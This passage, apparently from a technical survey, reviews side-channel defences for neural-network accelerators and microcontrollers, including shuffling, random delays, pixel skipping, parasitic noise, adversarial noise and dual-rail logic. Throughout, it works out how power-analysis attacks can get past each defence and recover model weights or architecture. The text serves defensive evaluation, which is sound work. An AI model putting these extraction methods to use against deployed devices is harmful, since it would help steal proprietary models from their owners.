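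Ganesan and colleagues claim that BlackJack increases the time for an attack to centuries. For a neuron with 64 inputs and 16 bins, they calculate 3 × 10⁵⁶ years at 1,000 traces per second. This assumes that the attacker needs a trace for every possible order, but CPA doesn't require that. Their own attack on an unshuffled network took 100 traces, so by the n² rule, 64 equally likely positions would raise this to 100 × 64² = 409,600 traces, which take less than seven minutes to collect at the same rate. Shuffling the neurons as well would increase the number of traces needed, but it would still be far below the number of possible orders.

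The bins also make the order less random. Each bin always starts with its lowest number, so a neuron's first multiplication uses one of the same 16 inputs, each with a probability of 1/16. For those inputs, an attacker who targets the first multiplication needs 256 times as many traces as without shuffling, even if the neuron has 768 inputs. With a full permutation of 768 inputs, the attacker would need about 590,000 times as many. Weights later in each bin are harder to locate because they can be used at more points in time.

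The experiments used too few traces to settle the matter. The team had no chip with BlackJack, so they calculated shuffled orders in advance and loaded them into an ordinary chip. With 16 weights, CPA succeeded after 30 traces without shuffling. With shuffling, it failed after 200 traces and, they report, still failed after 1,000. But the n² rule predicts that an attack on a full shuffle of 16 weights would need 30 × 256 = 7,680 traces. Summing would reduce this to about 480, but they report no attack that used it. A digit recogniser's accuracy fell from 92.9% to 11.7% with the wrongly recovered weights, little better than guessing, but this shows only that the attack had failed at that number of traces.

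Ganesan and colleagues also checked the circuit with CocoAlma, a program that searches hardware designs for leaks, including those caused by glitches. They found no leaks, which is good evidence that BlackJack itself doesn't reveal the order. But the processor still receives each index and uses it as a memory address, and the results of Veyrat-Charvillon and colleagues suggest that this step could leak.

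### A protected version of Fisher-Yates

BlackJack doesn't help companies that use standard microcontrollers, so Puškáč and colleagues changed the software to stop the division from directly revealing j.

Let m = i + 1 be the divisor at a given step. For each m, the program stores two secret numbers, s and u, chosen so that s × u leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by m. It draws two random numbers, r and r′, and computes

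t = (r × s + r′ × m) mod m

j = (t × u) mod m

The two secret numbers cancel out, so j is still r mod m. For example, with m = 10, the program might store s = 3 and u = 7, because 3 × 7 = 21, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 10. If r = 14 and r′ = 5, the first line gives 92 mod 10 = 2, and the second gives (2 × 7) mod 10 = 4, which equals r mod m. An attacker who reads the division learns 92 and 2, but not 4. The second line uses Blakely's method, which replaces division with doubling, addition and subtraction.

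Generating the order takes about 2.5 times as long as before for 100 inputs and 3.4 times as long for 1,000. The whole computation takes only 4% longer than with ordinary software shuffling for layers of 100 neurons, and 0.49% longer for layers of 1,000. Compared with no shuffling, it takes between 4% and 10% longer. The program also has to store the two secret tables, each nearly as long as the largest layer.

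These overheads are far below the average of 101% that Ganesan and colleagues measured for software shuffling, largely because the program generates one order for each layer instead of a new one for every neuron. But reusing an order gives an attacker more chances to read it. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, the program goes through the same list of indices 1,000 times during one inference. Averaging those readings within one trace would reduce the noise by a factor of about 32.

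Puškáč and colleagues tested a network with layers of 7, 5, 4 and 3 neurons on a Cortex-M4. Without protection, CPA recovered a weight of 1.43 after a few hundred traces. With protection, it recovered only the sign, even after 50,000 traces. This exceeds the n² rule's prediction for seven inputs, which is 49 times the unprotected number, or perhaps 15,000 to 25,000 traces. However, they searched each moment separately and did not sum the measurements across the seven multiplications. Summing works best when the other six inputs are held constant, as they were in this test.

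Puškáč and colleagues suspect that the attack got the sign right only because most of the other values in the calculation were positive. The second weight for which they show results, 0.99, is also positive, so the results can't rule this out.

They also didn't try to read the division in their own program. They argue that it resists the attack by Ganesan and colleagues because of the number of secret tables an attacker would have to test.

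### Does the attacker have to guess the whole table?

Puškáč and colleagues accept that an attacker might learn t at every step. To calculate j, the attacker would also need the secret number u for each m. There are φ(m) possible values of u, where φ(m) is the count of whole numbers below m that share no factor greater than 1 with it. For m = 20 there are eight: 1, 3, 7, 9, 11, 13, 17 and 19. For a layer with 20 inputs, multiplying these counts for every m from 3 to 20 gives about 2⁴⁵ possible tables. Testing them all at one second per table would take about a million years.

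This calculation assumes that an attacker can test only complete tables, but the algorithm lets an attacker test them one entry at a time. With 20 inputs, the first step (m = 20) decides which input goes to the last position, and no later step changes it. An attacker can therefore study the last multiplication in each neuron and ignore the other 17 table entries. Only eight guesses remain, and the correct one will make the CPA predictions match the traces.

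The attacker doesn't need to guess, because the table stays the same from one inference to the next, so the same t always produces the same j. If u is 3, for example, t = 7 always gives j = 21 mod 20 = 1, which moves the second input to the end. The attacker can sort the traces into 20 groups according to t. Within each group, each neuron's last multiplication always uses the same input, just as it would without shuffling. Running CPA on a group with each of the 20 inputs in turn identifies that input and recovers its weight.

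Across the 20 groups, every input appears in the last position once. If an ordinary attack takes 300 traces, about 6,000 are enough to recover all the weights of a neuron. The same traces work for the other neurons in the layer because all the neurons follow the same order. An attacker who did want the whole table could find its entries one at a time, with at most 2 + 2 + 4 + … + 8 = 126 guesses instead of 2⁴⁵.

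This attack is theoretical and depends on reading t reliably from a single trace. Ganesan and colleagues did this for ordinary Fisher-Yates on a slower type of processor. If an attacker can read t, as Puškáč and colleagues allow, the size of the table offers almost no protection.

Choosing a new table for every inference would break up most of the groups, but not all. When t is 0, j is 0 whatever the secret number is. When m is 20 and t is 10, j is always 10 because u is odd. One inference in 20 would still put the first input last, and another one in 20 would put the eleventh input last.

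A better solution is to avoid division. Veyrat-Charvillon and colleagues drew every j from the full range of positions, which needs no remainder if the length of the list is a power of 2. Shuffling 16 entries took 362 clock cycles on their microcontroller. Some orders become slightly more likely than others, but they found that this bias matters less than even a minor leak about the order. A layer with 784 inputs would need 240 dummy inputs to reach 1,024, adding about 31% more multiplications. The program would still use each j as an address when it swaps two entries, and it would still read the finished list during inference, so both steps would need their own leakage tests.

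## Random delays, dummy operations and skipped operations

Shuffling changes when a multiplication runs by swapping it with another one. A chip can also change the timing of its operations without reordering them, by waiting for a random time, running dummy operations whose results it discards, or skipping some of the network's real operations. Each method shifts the later operations in time, so an attacker who compares the same moment across many traces mixes readings from different operations, as with shuffling.

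All three methods work only if the attacker can't tell what the chip did in a given run. If a delay or dummy operation looks different from a real multiplication, the attacker can cut it out of every trace. If the attacker can see that the chip skipped a multiplication, they can leave it out of their predictions.

### How far the operations move

Random delays accumulate, so later operations are harder to locate in a trace than earlier ones. Suppose a chip waits 0, 1, 2 or 3 clock cycles before each multiplication, with equal probability. The first multiplication can occur at four possible moments, but the hundredth comes after 100 waits, and its timing has a standard deviation of about 11 cycles. At its most likely moment, the hundredth multiplication appears in one trace out of 28. By the n² rule for shuffling, an attack on that single moment needs about 780 times as many traces as it would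 without the delays, compared with 16 times as many for the first multiplication.

Dummy operations have a similar effect. Suppose a neuron with 784 inputs also performs 784 dummy multiplications at random places in the sequence, which doubles its running time. The middle real multiplication then falls at its most likely position in about one trace out of 50, so attacking it takes about 2,500 times as many traces. The first real multiplication still comes first in half of all runs, so attacking it takes only four times as many. Fully shuffling the 784 real multiplications would increase the number of traces needed for each one by a factor of about 615,000, without any extra multiplications. Dummy operations make more sense where a chip has few independent operations to reorder.

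Skipping operations takes no extra time and can save some. However, it changes the network's output, so the designer has to find operations that the network can do without.

### Random delays in activation functions

Batina and colleagues showed that an activation function's running time reveals which function it is. In *A Desynchronization-Based Countermeasure Against Side-Channel Analysis of Neural Networks*, Breier, Jap, Hou and Bhasin tried to hide these timing differences by desynchronization, the usual name for misaligning traces with random timing. They ran three activation functions on a Cortex-M4 at 7 MHz, with 2,000 random inputs for each, and then added a random delay to every activation.

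| Function | Average time without delay | Average time with delay | Range with delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.02 ms | 6.31 ms | 2.69–9.93 ms |
| Sigmoid | 0.45 ms | 6.72 ms | 3.11–10.01 ms |
| Tanh | 0.52 ms | 6.81 ms | 3.40–9.88 ms |

Breier and colleagues say they drew the delays from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.6 ms and a variance equivalent to a standard deviation of 3.2 ms. These figures can't be right, because about 42% of such delays would be negative, and the measured delays average more than 6 ms, which is more than ten times the stated mean.

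The delay has the same average for every function, so it doesn't change the differences between their average times. Sigmoid takes 0.43 ms longer than ReLU without the delay and 0.41 ms longer with it. If the delay has a standard deviation of 2 ms, which fits the measured range, averaging 400 timings reduces the uncertainty to 0.1 ms, which is enough to tell the two apart. A layer of 400 neurons provides that many timings in a single inference. Sigmoid and tanh differ by only 0.07 ms, so telling them apart would take about 13,000 timings.

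Breier and colleagues' test of the countermeasure couldn't reveal this weakness. For each function, they compared 5,000 timings for a fixed input with 5,000 for random inputs, and the t-scores stayed below 4.5. This checks whether timing depends on the input, but it doesn't compare the timings of different functions, which is what the attacker does.

The test was also not very sensitive. For a single activation with a 2 ms standard deviation, two groups of 5,000 timings would reach a score of 4.5 only if their averages differed by about 0.18 ms, which is more than the entire 0.16 ms range of the unprotected tanh timings. *Beyond TVLA* (Mikulec, Breier and Hou, 2026) proposes a test that compares whole distributions instead of averages. On a shuffled network, this test detected leakage that the t-test had missed.

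The paper reports an overhead of 2.8–11% in its abstract and 2.6–11% in its text. Both ranges are for a neuron with 4,096 inputs in VGG-19, an image classifier far too large for this microcontroller. By the paper's timings, one multiplication and addition together take about 0.023 ms. A ReLU neuron with 100 inputs would therefore take 2.3 ms without the delay and nearly four times as long with it.

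The same four researchers and three others later attacked this kind of delay in *A Constant-Time Implementation Methodology for Activation Functions on Microcontrollers*. Their profiled attack, which used timings of known functions as the profile, still worked on ReLU, sigmoid and tanh. They replaced the delays with the constant-time functions described earlier, which use dummy arithmetic where a function would otherwise finish early. The dummy arithmetic needs to resemble real computation only if the attacker can measure power as well as time.

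### How an attacker removes delays

An attacker can often undo a delay before starting CPA. They choose a short stretch of one trace that contains a recognisable operation, slide it along each other trace, and calculate how well it matches at every position. They then shift the traces so that the best matches line up.

Suppose a multiplication gives readings close to 2, 9 and 4, while a waiting loop gives a steady 1. One trace reads 1, 1, 2, 9, 4 and another reads 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 8, 4. The multiplication pattern fits best starting at the third reading of the first trace and the fifth of the second, so the attacker shifts the second trace two readings earlier. The match only has to be approximate. The difference between 9 and 8 may come from the data, and CPA relies on such differences.

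If the chip waits many times during a run, the attacker cannot realign the trace with one shift and has to cut it into pieces. *Double Strike* divides the published methods into two groups. Some find the delays and remove them, as Durvaux, Renauld and colleagues did in 2012 with hidden Markov models, which infer the most likely sequence of hidden steps from noisy readings. Others find the operations under attack, such as particular memory accesses, and discard everything else.

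A software delay is usually a loop that repeats the same few instructions, which makes it easy to recognise. The delays of Breier and colleagues are even easier for an attacker to deal with because they occur only at the activation function. They don't affect the first neuron's multiplications, and every later neuron begins with a long, regular run of multiplications that an attacker can use to align traces. Breier and colleagues designed the delays to hide timing and did not test them against CPA.

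### Hiding the exact input

Even with perfectly aligned traces, CPA requires the attacker to know the inputs. The Parasite defence slightly changes each input before it reaches the network, so the attacker does not know the exact values the network uses.

The idea began as a defence against attackers who extract a ReLU network by querying it to find the bends in its output. Chabanne, Despiegel and Guiga (2020), in *A Protection against the Extraction of Neural Network Models*, add false bends by inserting a small convolutional network between two layers. They train this "parasitic" network to output its input plus a little random noise, so the main network still gives nearly the same answers. Their parasitic network has four layers with 5 × 5 filters, and can be applied to only some of a layer's neurons.

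*Software protections for artificial neural networks*, a thesis on this work, acknowledges that a fixed parasite does not stop power analysis. The attacker knows the parasite's inputs, so they can recover its weights like those of any other first layer and then calculate its outputs.

In *Parasite*, Chabanne, Danger and colleagues (2021) put a different parasite in front of the network at each run. The attacker sends in a pixel x and predicts the power for w × x, but the chip multiplies the weight w by a number slightly different from x, and the difference changes from run to run.

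They tested the idea only in simulation, on the image classifier MobileNetV2, giving the attacker ideal conditions. With 128 traces and a one-layer parasite, the results depended heavily on the noise:

| Standard deviation of the parasite's noise | Accuracy of the extracted network |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 71.41% |
| 0.1 | 12.9% |

The original network's accuracy was also 71.41%, so the weaker noise gave no useful protection. The recovered weights became less accurate in deeper layers, because each layer's errors make the attacker's inputs for the next layer less reliable.

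The 12.9% comes from only 128 traces, so it is weak evidence about an attacker who records 100,000. If the parasites' errors average out to zero, they act as extra noise, which more traces can overcome. For example, if pixels are random between 0 and 1 and power rises in proportion to the product, noise of 0.1 reduces the correlation by only about 5%, so the attack needs about 12% more traces. Real chips leak something closer to the number of 1 bits. The noise completely scrambles the lowest bits of a product but usually leaves the highest bits unchanged, so an attacker can predict those and ignore the rest. This may give only approximate weights, but those can be enough.

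The chip also needs a supply of parasites. If it picks them from a small stored set, an attacker who can recognise each parasite from its power pattern could sort the traces by parasite and treat each group as if the parasite were fixed.

### Skipping pixels at random

*MACPruning* (Ding, Gongye and colleagues, 2025) relies on the fact that an image classifier can often recognise a picture with many pixels missing. At each inference, the chip skips some of the input pixels and all their multiplications in the first layer, which changes both the timing and the attacker's predictions. The method protects only the first layer, on the grounds that an attacker needs that layer's outputs to attack the next one.

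In the simplest version, the chip keeps each pixel with probability p, and the designers fine-tune the network on images with random pixels missing. For harder pictures they add a map of important pixels, which the chip never skips. To make the map, they train an importance score for every pixel and select a fixed share q with the highest scores. The chip keeps each of the remaining pixels with probability

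(p − q) / (1 − q)

so that a share p is still active on average. With p = 0.7 and q = 0.4, the chip processes every important pixel and half of the others. For CIFAR-10 photographs, the important pixels lie mostly near the centre. The chip starts in the top left corner, so an attacker who works through the weights in order meets unimportant pixels first.

A small example shows why Ding and colleagues expected this to be so effective. Suppose a neuron's first three products are 15, 2 and 8. If the chip processes the third pixel, there are four possibilities:

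| Earlier pixels skipped | Position of the third product | Running sum afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | Third | 25 |
| First | Second | 10 |
| Second | Second | 23 |
| Both | First | 8 |

With p = 0.5, each row occurs in one inference out of eight, and the chip skips the third pixel in the remaining half. An attacker who expects a running sum of 25 in the third position is right in only an eighth of the traces, so they need 8² = 64 times as many. Every further weight doubles the number of possibilities. For the jth weight in general, the number of traces grows by a factor of

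R = 1 / ( p² × max(p, 1 − p)^(2(j − 1)) )

which is 4ʲ when p = 0.5. Ding and colleagues count a weight as safe once R reaches 1,000, because an attack that took 1,000 traces then takes a million. With p = 0.5, that happens at the fifth weight.

The measurements used electromagnetic traces from a Cortex-M4 at 168 MHz, in sets of 100,000, and the signal weakened as the formula predicts. The analysis used the known weights to find the moment when each operation's signal was strongest, and did not realign the traces. The results therefore confirm how much misalignment the method causes, but do not show that an attacker would be unable to correct it.

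With p = 0.7 and q = 0.4, MobileNetV2's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 93.15% to about 91.5%, and inference took 0.61% longer. Skipping at random without a map lengthened inference by only 0.27% but reduced accuracy by twice as much.

### A better attacker removes the exponential growth

The factor of 4ʲ assumes that the attacker uses only one row of a table like the one above. Ding and colleagues also calculated an upper limit for an attacker who combines all the sequences that put the target multiplication at the same moment. The table below uses their formulas to compare the two for p = 0.5.

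| Weight | Extra factor, one sequence | Extra factor, sequences combined |
|---|---|---|
| 3rd | 64 | 16 |
| 5th | 1,024 | 28 |
| 10th | 1 million | 66 |
| 27th | 1.8 × 10¹⁶ | 167 |
| 160th | 2 × 10⁹⁶ | about 1,000 |

The combined factor grows by only about six per weight. By the designers' own standard, 159 weights are exposed instead of four. The designers answer that MobileNetV2's first layer has 864 weights, and that an attacker would need about 70% of them for a useful copy of the layer.

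They also call this attacker purely theoretical, because each sequence leads to a different running sum and so needs a different prediction. But their threat model allows the attacker to choose the inputs. If every pixel except the target is zero, the skipped products are all zero, so the running sum is the same in every sequence. Some candidate weights would still give the same predictions. The attacker could separate them by setting a second pixel to a nonzero value, but this would increase the effort by roughly another factor of four, since the chip would have to process both pixels.

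The figure of 864 is also misleading. MobileNetV2's first layer has 32 filters of 27 weights each, and the chip starts a new running sum for each filter. An attacker who can recognise where each sum begins can restart the count there, so no weight comes later than 27th, where the factor is 167. None of the 864 weights would then meet the designers' standard of 1,000.

The map of important pixels creates a further problem for convolutional networks, because a filter uses the same weights everywhere in the image, including the centre, where the chip skips few pixels. An attacker could ignore the well-protected corner and recover the filter from the centre, a possibility Ding and colleagues don't consider.

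### How the skipping shows in a trace

Casalino, Méndez Real and colleagues broke MACPruning more directly in *Double Strike*, published in January 2026. They identified which pixels the chip had skipped in each trace and used this information to recover the important weights.

The original description has the processor check every pixel before deciding whether to multiply. It first looks the pixel up in the map. If the pixel is unimportant, it then looks at a random bit. This leads to three different sequences of instructions:

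| Pixel | Looks up the map | Looks at a random bit | Multiplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important | Yes | No | Yes |
| Unimportant, processed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unimportant, skipped | Yes | Yes | No |

Each sequence has its own length and shape in the power trace. Casalino and colleagues use this in four steps:

1. They work out what the three patterns look like, from their knowledge of the program and the processor.
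2. They slide the patterns along each trace and label every section with the one that fits best. The important pixels should appear in the same places in every trace, so the attacker can keep the largest group of traces that agree and discard the rest.
3. They set the skipped pixels to zero in their own copy of each input. Their predicted running sums then match what the chip computed.
4. They cut out the sections for important pixels and join them together. The same multiplication now falls at the same moment in every trace.

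After that, they run ordinary CPA. They tested this on a Cortex-M4 at 7.37 MHz, using a first layer of five neurons with 32 inputs each. They attacked the second to eighth weights of each neuron, 35 in total, 25 of them important. The chip skipped unimportant pixels half the time. They repeated each attack on five sets of 50,000 traces and counted a weight as recovered only if the correct value ranked first in all five.

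| Attack | Weights recovered |
|---|---|
| MACPruning off | 34 of 35 |
| MACPruning on, ordinary CPA | 3 of 25 important weights |
| MACPruning on, traces preprocessed | 24 of 25 important weights |

With preprocessing, the attack missed only one important weight, which it had also missed with MACPruning off. The preprocessing therefore seems to have removed the countermeasure's whole benefit. The three weights that ordinary CPA recovered were near the start of the first neuron, where the chip had skipped at most one earlier pixel.

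The attack also recovered all ten unimportant weights it targeted, which surprised the team because they had cut those multiplications out of the traces. The processor still leaked information about each weight during the next multiplication, probably because of how it handles its multiply-and-add instruction. In these ten cases the next pixel was important, so its section stayed in the trace. The team calculates that if k unimportant pixels come between the targeted weight's pixel and the next important one, the attack needs 2ᵏ times as many traces, since it depends on the chip skipping all k of them.

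An attacker shouldn't need this accident, because the labels already show in which traces the chip processed a given unimportant pixel. They could keep only those traces and align them on the pixel's multiplication. Since the chip processes the pixel half the time, this should take about twice as many traces as an attack on an important weight, however many pixels come before it.

### How far the result goes

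Ding and colleagues had not released their code, so Casalino and colleagues wrote their own version from the published description. The original program might produce less distinct patterns, but it would still contain the checks, because Ding and colleagues list a conditional check before each multiplication and count its clock cycles.

The test layer was very small, and the evaluation board gave clean traces of a slow processor. Casalino and colleagues also tuned the pattern-matching threshold to give the fewest wrong labels, which an attacker could do only on a device whose map they already knew. On a noisier device, some labels would be wrong, and one wrong label changes the predicted running sum for the rest of the neuron.

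In the tests of the attack on MACPruning, the attacker already knew all the earlier weights when attacking each new one. The tests also left out the first weight, which has too many tied candidates. A real attacker has to rely on their own earlier results, and even a 96% success rate per weight would recover all 32 weights of a neuron only about a quarter of the time. This problem affects the attack on the unprotected network just as much, so it doesn't make MACPruning any safer than no protection.

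### Does a version without branches fail too?

The obvious repair is to remove the conditional checks. Casalino and colleagues describe such a version and argue that it fails as well. Their argument has five steps:

1. For every pixel, the repaired program calculates whether to process or skip it, without branching, and then calls one of two functions. One multiplies and adds, and the other returns the running sum unchanged.
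2. The two functions do different work, so they leave different patterns in the trace. The attacker can still see whether the chip processed a pixel.
3. An important pixel now looks the same as an unimportant one that the chip happened to process, so a single trace no longer reveals the map.
4. The chip processes important pixels in every run and the others only in some. After enough traces, the pixels that it has never skipped are the important ones.
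5. With the map, the attacker can cut out and join the important sections as before.

The fourth step needs very few traces. If the chip skips unimportant pixels half the time, the chance that it processes a given one in all 20 of 20 traces is less than one in a million. Even with 784 pixels, the attacker would almost certainly have the correct map after 20 traces, provided the labels were right. If the labels were occasionally wrong, the attacker could still separate pixels that the chip processes nearly always from those it processes about half the time.

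The attacker may not need the map. Once they can see which pixels the chip processed in a given run, they can calculate the running sum and locate every multiplication, whether or not the pixel is important.

The argument therefore depends on the second step, which is plausible because a function that multiplies is easy to tell apart from one that doesn't. But Casalino and colleagues report no measurements of the repaired version. They conclude that pruning itself is the root cause of the vulnerability, which goes a little too far because their argument covers only designs in which skipping a pixel looks different from processing it.

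### Replacing skips with dummy multiplications

A designer could counter the second step by making the chip perform a dummy multiplication whenever it skips a pixel. How well this works depends on the values it multiplies.

The simplest dummy replaces the pixel with zero. The product is always zero and the running sum doesn't change, so fewer wires flip than in most real multiplications, and the attacker may be able to pick out the dummies. Another dummy multiplies the real pixel by the real weight and adds the product to a second running sum that the chip later discards. This looks like a real multiplication, but the chip uses the secret weight with a known input in every run, which skipping was supposed to prevent.

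The best dummy operation multiplies two random numbers and adds the product to a sum that is discarded. In the ideal case, the attacker can't tell it from a real multiplication, so pattern matching fails and the argument of Casalino and colleagues no longer holds.

But the dummy operations also remove the misalignment, because every pixel now takes the same time and each multiplication happens at the same moment in every run. Only the running sum is still uncertain, and an attacker can remove that uncertainty by setting all the other pixels to zero. An unimportant weight then appears in half the traces, which makes the attack four times as long, while an important weight appears in all of them and has no protection.

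The chip would have to insert extra dummy operations at random places to restore the misalignment. This would make it slower than the unprotected network, whereas MACPruning was appealing because it added less than 1% to MobileNetV2's running time.

The processor must also avoid leaking the choice between real and dummy operations while making it. To choose between two values without branching, code often builds a 32-bit number that is either all 0s or all 1s and combines it with both values, as the constant-time activation functions do. The all-0s and all-1s numbers differ in every bit, so they are about as easy to tell apart as two numbers can be on a chip that leaks the Hamming weight. An attacker who reads the choice from a single trace can separate the real multiplications from the dummies, even if the multiplications themselves look identical.

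## Added noise and constant power

A designer can also change the power signal itself without changing the order or timing of the computation. One way is to add enough random power use to hide the part that depends on the data. Another is to build a circuit that draws the same power for every value. An attacker's success depends on the signal-to-noise ratio, so making the noise ten times stronger protects a weight as well as making the signal ten times weaker. The two methods differ in the resources they need and in how an attacker can undo them.

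### How noise raises the number of traces

Suppose a chip stores a random 8-bit value and draws one unit of power for each 1 bit. Each bit contributes a variance of ¼, so the signal has a variance V of 2. If the noise has variance σ², the correlation between the correct predictions and the readings is

ρ = √( V / (V + σ²) )

A wrong guess whose predictions have nothing to do with the right ones has a true correlation of zero. With N traces, its measured correlation scatters around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√N. If the attacker wants the correct guess to reach five times that scatter, ρ has to equal 5/√N, which gives

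N = 25/ρ² = 25 × (1 + σ²/V)

| Noise σ | Correlation ρ | Traces N |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 38 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 75 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 1,275 |
| 20 | 0.07 | 5,025 |
| 40 | 0.035 | 20,025 |

Doubling weak noise from 1 to 2 only doubles the number of traces. Once noise dominates, each doubling multiplies it by about four.

In a neural network, wrong guesses are often closely related to the right one. If a wrong guess's predictions have correlation r with the correct ones, ruling it out under strong noise takes a number of traces roughly proportional to 1/(ρ²(1 − r)). A wrong guess with r = 0.99 therefore takes about 100 times as many traces to rule out as an unrelated one. This may help explain why Qaiss and colleagues found in simulation that even a little noise could increase the number of traces a hundredfold, far more than the table suggests.

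Adding noise also takes energy. If 400 extra register bits take new random values in every cycle, they add a variance of 100 (σ = 10) and draw 200 units on average, fifty times as much as the 8-bit value. Variance and energy both grow in proportion to the number of bits, so doubling the attacker's work requires twice as much energy for noise.

A generator that switches 20 bits on or off together, using a single random bit, also gives σ = 10 but draws only 10 units on average. However, the readings fall into two separate groups, from 0 to 8 and from 20 to 28. Unless other noise blurs the groups, the attacker can tell which state the generator was in and subtract its contribution.

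### Averaging and filtering

An attacker can run the same input many times and average the readings, which preserves the signal and partly cancels noise that doesn't depend on the data. Averaging 100 runs reduces σ from 20 to 2, so 75 of these averages are enough for the attack in the table.

But those averages take 7,500 traces, more than the 5,025 the attacker would need without averaging. CPA already combines all the traces, so averaging them first mainly saves storage and computing time. The noise delays the attack by the factor in the formula but does not prevent it.

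Filtering can do better because it removes noise without extra traces. The usual noise source on an FPGA is a ring oscillator, a loop with an odd number of inverters. Its output can never settle, so it keeps switching at its own frequency. If that frequency is far from the frequencies that carry the data, a filter can remove the oscillation and keep the signal. In the attacks in *Power-Based Attacks on Spatial DNN Accelerators* (Li, Tiwari and Orshansky, 2021), the chip ran at 1.5 MHz and a filter removed most of the signal above 25 MHz. A filter has more trouble removing the slower changes in power that occur when a noise generator turns its oscillators on and off at random.

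### Noise aimed at the attacker's neural network

Some attackers train a neural network to analyze power traces. In *Defense against ML-based Power Side-channel Attacks on DNN Accelerators with Adversarial Attacks*, Yan, Chang and Zhang (2023) designed noise to cause errors in such a network. Their attacker rents part of the cloud FPGA on which a victim is running NVDLA, Nvidia's open-source accelerator. A sensor circuit records the supply voltage, and the attacker's network uses the recording to list the layers in the victim's model. The attack recovers the model's architecture but not its weights.

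The defence, AIAShield, borrows the idea of adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes calculated to make a network give wrong answers. The defender works as follows:

1. They train their own version of the attacker's network, using traces from an identical board.
2. For each moment in the trace, they calculate whether a higher or a lower voltage would increase that network's errors.
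3. During inference, they turn on ring oscillators at the moments when a lower voltage helps.

In a second version, the defender first searches for an architecture that performs badly, then calculates noise that makes the attacker's network output that architecture. Yan and colleagues tested this on 200 random networks for each of two image sets. The table gives the results for CIFAR-10 photographs, on which the victims' networks averaged 60.3% accuracy. The layer error rate is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct the attacker's list of layers, divided by the true number of layers.

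| Type of noise | Layer error rate | Accuracy of attacker's model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 37.1% | 51.8% |
| Random sine waves | 74.9% | 63.0% |
| Levelling the voltage | 74.3% | 51.5% |
| AIAShield | 75.3% | 42.9% |

Two of the older methods scrambled the list of layers about as thoroughly as AIAShield, but AIAShield led the attacker to a worse architecture. This hardly mattered on handwritten digits, where the attacker's model still reached 93.8% accuracy, compared with 95.4% for the original models.

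The attacker in these tests trusts the recovered architecture. For CIFAR-10, the decoy was a network with one convolutional layer and one fully connected layer. A real attacker would have to train the recovered architecture, would see that it performed badly, and could choose a well-known architecture instead.

Yan and colleagues also tried four attack networks that differed from the defender's version. The noise still worked, though less well, with the attacker's accuracy on CIFAR-10 between 45.1% and 49.9%. They don't report testing an attacker who trained on protected traces, which is the obvious way to adapt. An attacker who knows the method could generate similar noise for their own training examples. The defender also uses one noise pattern for every run of a given model, so the pattern may be a clue to the architecture.

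A fixed pattern does not protect the weights either. If the oscillators add the same amount of power at the same moment in every run, they raise the average reading but leave the correlation unchanged.

The noise generator contains 2,048 ring oscillators and uses 8,251 LUTs, 10.1% as many as the accelerator. That percentage is low because the accelerator, NVDLA, is large. The generator is almost as big as BoMaNet, the Boolean-masked network described earlier. Yan and colleagues compare the generator's area with that of other defences, but not its energy use, which could be considerable because the oscillators are designed to consume power.

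### Changing the clock and the supply voltage

A chip can also vary its clock frequency. The hundredth cycle comes after 10 microseconds at 10 MHz and after 12.5 microseconds at 8 MHz, so random frequencies make the same operation appear at different times in different traces. Shifting the clock's phase moves each tick by only a fraction of a cycle. *Pareto Frequency-Aware Power Side-Channel Countermeasure Exploration on CNN Systolic Array* (Zhang, Mu and colleagues, 2023) applies frequency variation to a systolic array, a grid of MAC units that pass data to their neighbours at every clock tick.

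With 16 well-separated frequencies, an attacker who watches a single moment would need up to 256 times as many traces, by the n² rule for shuffling. But the clock ticks are often visible in a trace, so the attacker can measure their spacing and stretch or compress each trace to a common length, which removes most of the misalignment. If the frequency changes during the run, the attacker has to do this piece by piece.

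Varying the supply voltage changes the height of the power trace. Switching power is proportional to V², so lowering the voltage from 1 V to 0.9 V cuts it by 19%. If a chip draws 100 units regardless of the data, that falls to 81, a change far larger than the few units that depend on a weight. The attacker can therefore easily identify the voltage of each trace, sort the traces by voltage and analyse each group separately.

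Researchers have developed attacks of this kind against encryption hardware. Chai and Kang, in *A New Power Analysis Attack and a Countermeasure in Embedded Systems*, identify the voltage and frequency in use, then run an ordinary power analysis. Galli, Lattari and colleagues (2025), in *A Deep Learning-Assisted Template Attack Against Dynamic Frequency Scaling Countermeasures*, use deep learning in a profiled attack on chips whose clock frequency changes.

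Using several voltages at once makes sorting harder. *Island-based random dynamic voltage scaling vs ML-enhanced power side-channel attacks* describes an encryption chip divided into "islands", each with its own random supply voltage. If each island can use five voltages, three islands have 125 combinations and four have 625. The designers built a machine-learning attack specifically against this defence. Using 200,000 traces, it worked with up to three independent voltages but failed with four. This is better evidence than most noise defences have, because the attack was adapted to the defence. But 200,000 traces is a modest number, and the result is little evidence that the defence would protect neural networks, whose owners keep the same weights for years.

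### The same power for every value

Dual-rail precharge logic aims to keep power consumption constant instead of adding noise. In WDDL, the version MaskedNet used for its sign bits, each bit has a pair of wires, and exactly one of them rises after every reset to 0.

An ordinary 5-bit register flips five bits when it goes from 15 to 16, but only one when it goes from 15 to 14. With dual-rail logic, five wires rise and five fall in every cycle, whatever the numbers. Logic gates need the same treatment. A dual-rail AND gate computes its output and the opposite separately:

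output = a AND b

opposite = (not a) OR (not b)

The values "not a" and "not b" already have their own wires, so the circuit needs no inverters. With only AND and OR gates, a wire that starts at 0 can rise just once before the next reset, which also prevents glitches.

A dual-rail circuit needs at least twice as many gates and wires as an ordinary one, and it spends part of every cycle on the reset. Its data wires also use roughly four times the energy, because one wire of each pair rises in every cycle, while an ordinary wire carrying random bits rises in a quarter of all cycles.

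In 2024, Wu and colleagues applied dual-rail precharge logic to a systolic array for neural networks. A systolic array suits this logic because a designer can balance one MAC unit and copy it across the grid.

The remaining leak depends on how closely the two wires in each pair match in the energy they need. In the earlier example, with σ = 10, the attack took 1,275 traces. If the wires differ by 10%, the signal becomes ten times weaker and the attack takes about 125,000 traces. A difference of 1% raises this to about 12.5 million. Matching wires that closely is hard on an FPGA, where the manufacturer has fixed the available wiring.

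The mismatch varies from pair to pair, so counting 1 bits may predict the leakage poorly. An attacker with an identical device can measure each pair's contribution before the attack.

Timing can unbalance a circuit too. In the AND gate above, the "opposite" wire rises as soon as one input arrives as 0, but the output wire rises only after both inputs arrive as 1s. The same number of wires rise in either case, but when they rise depends on the data.

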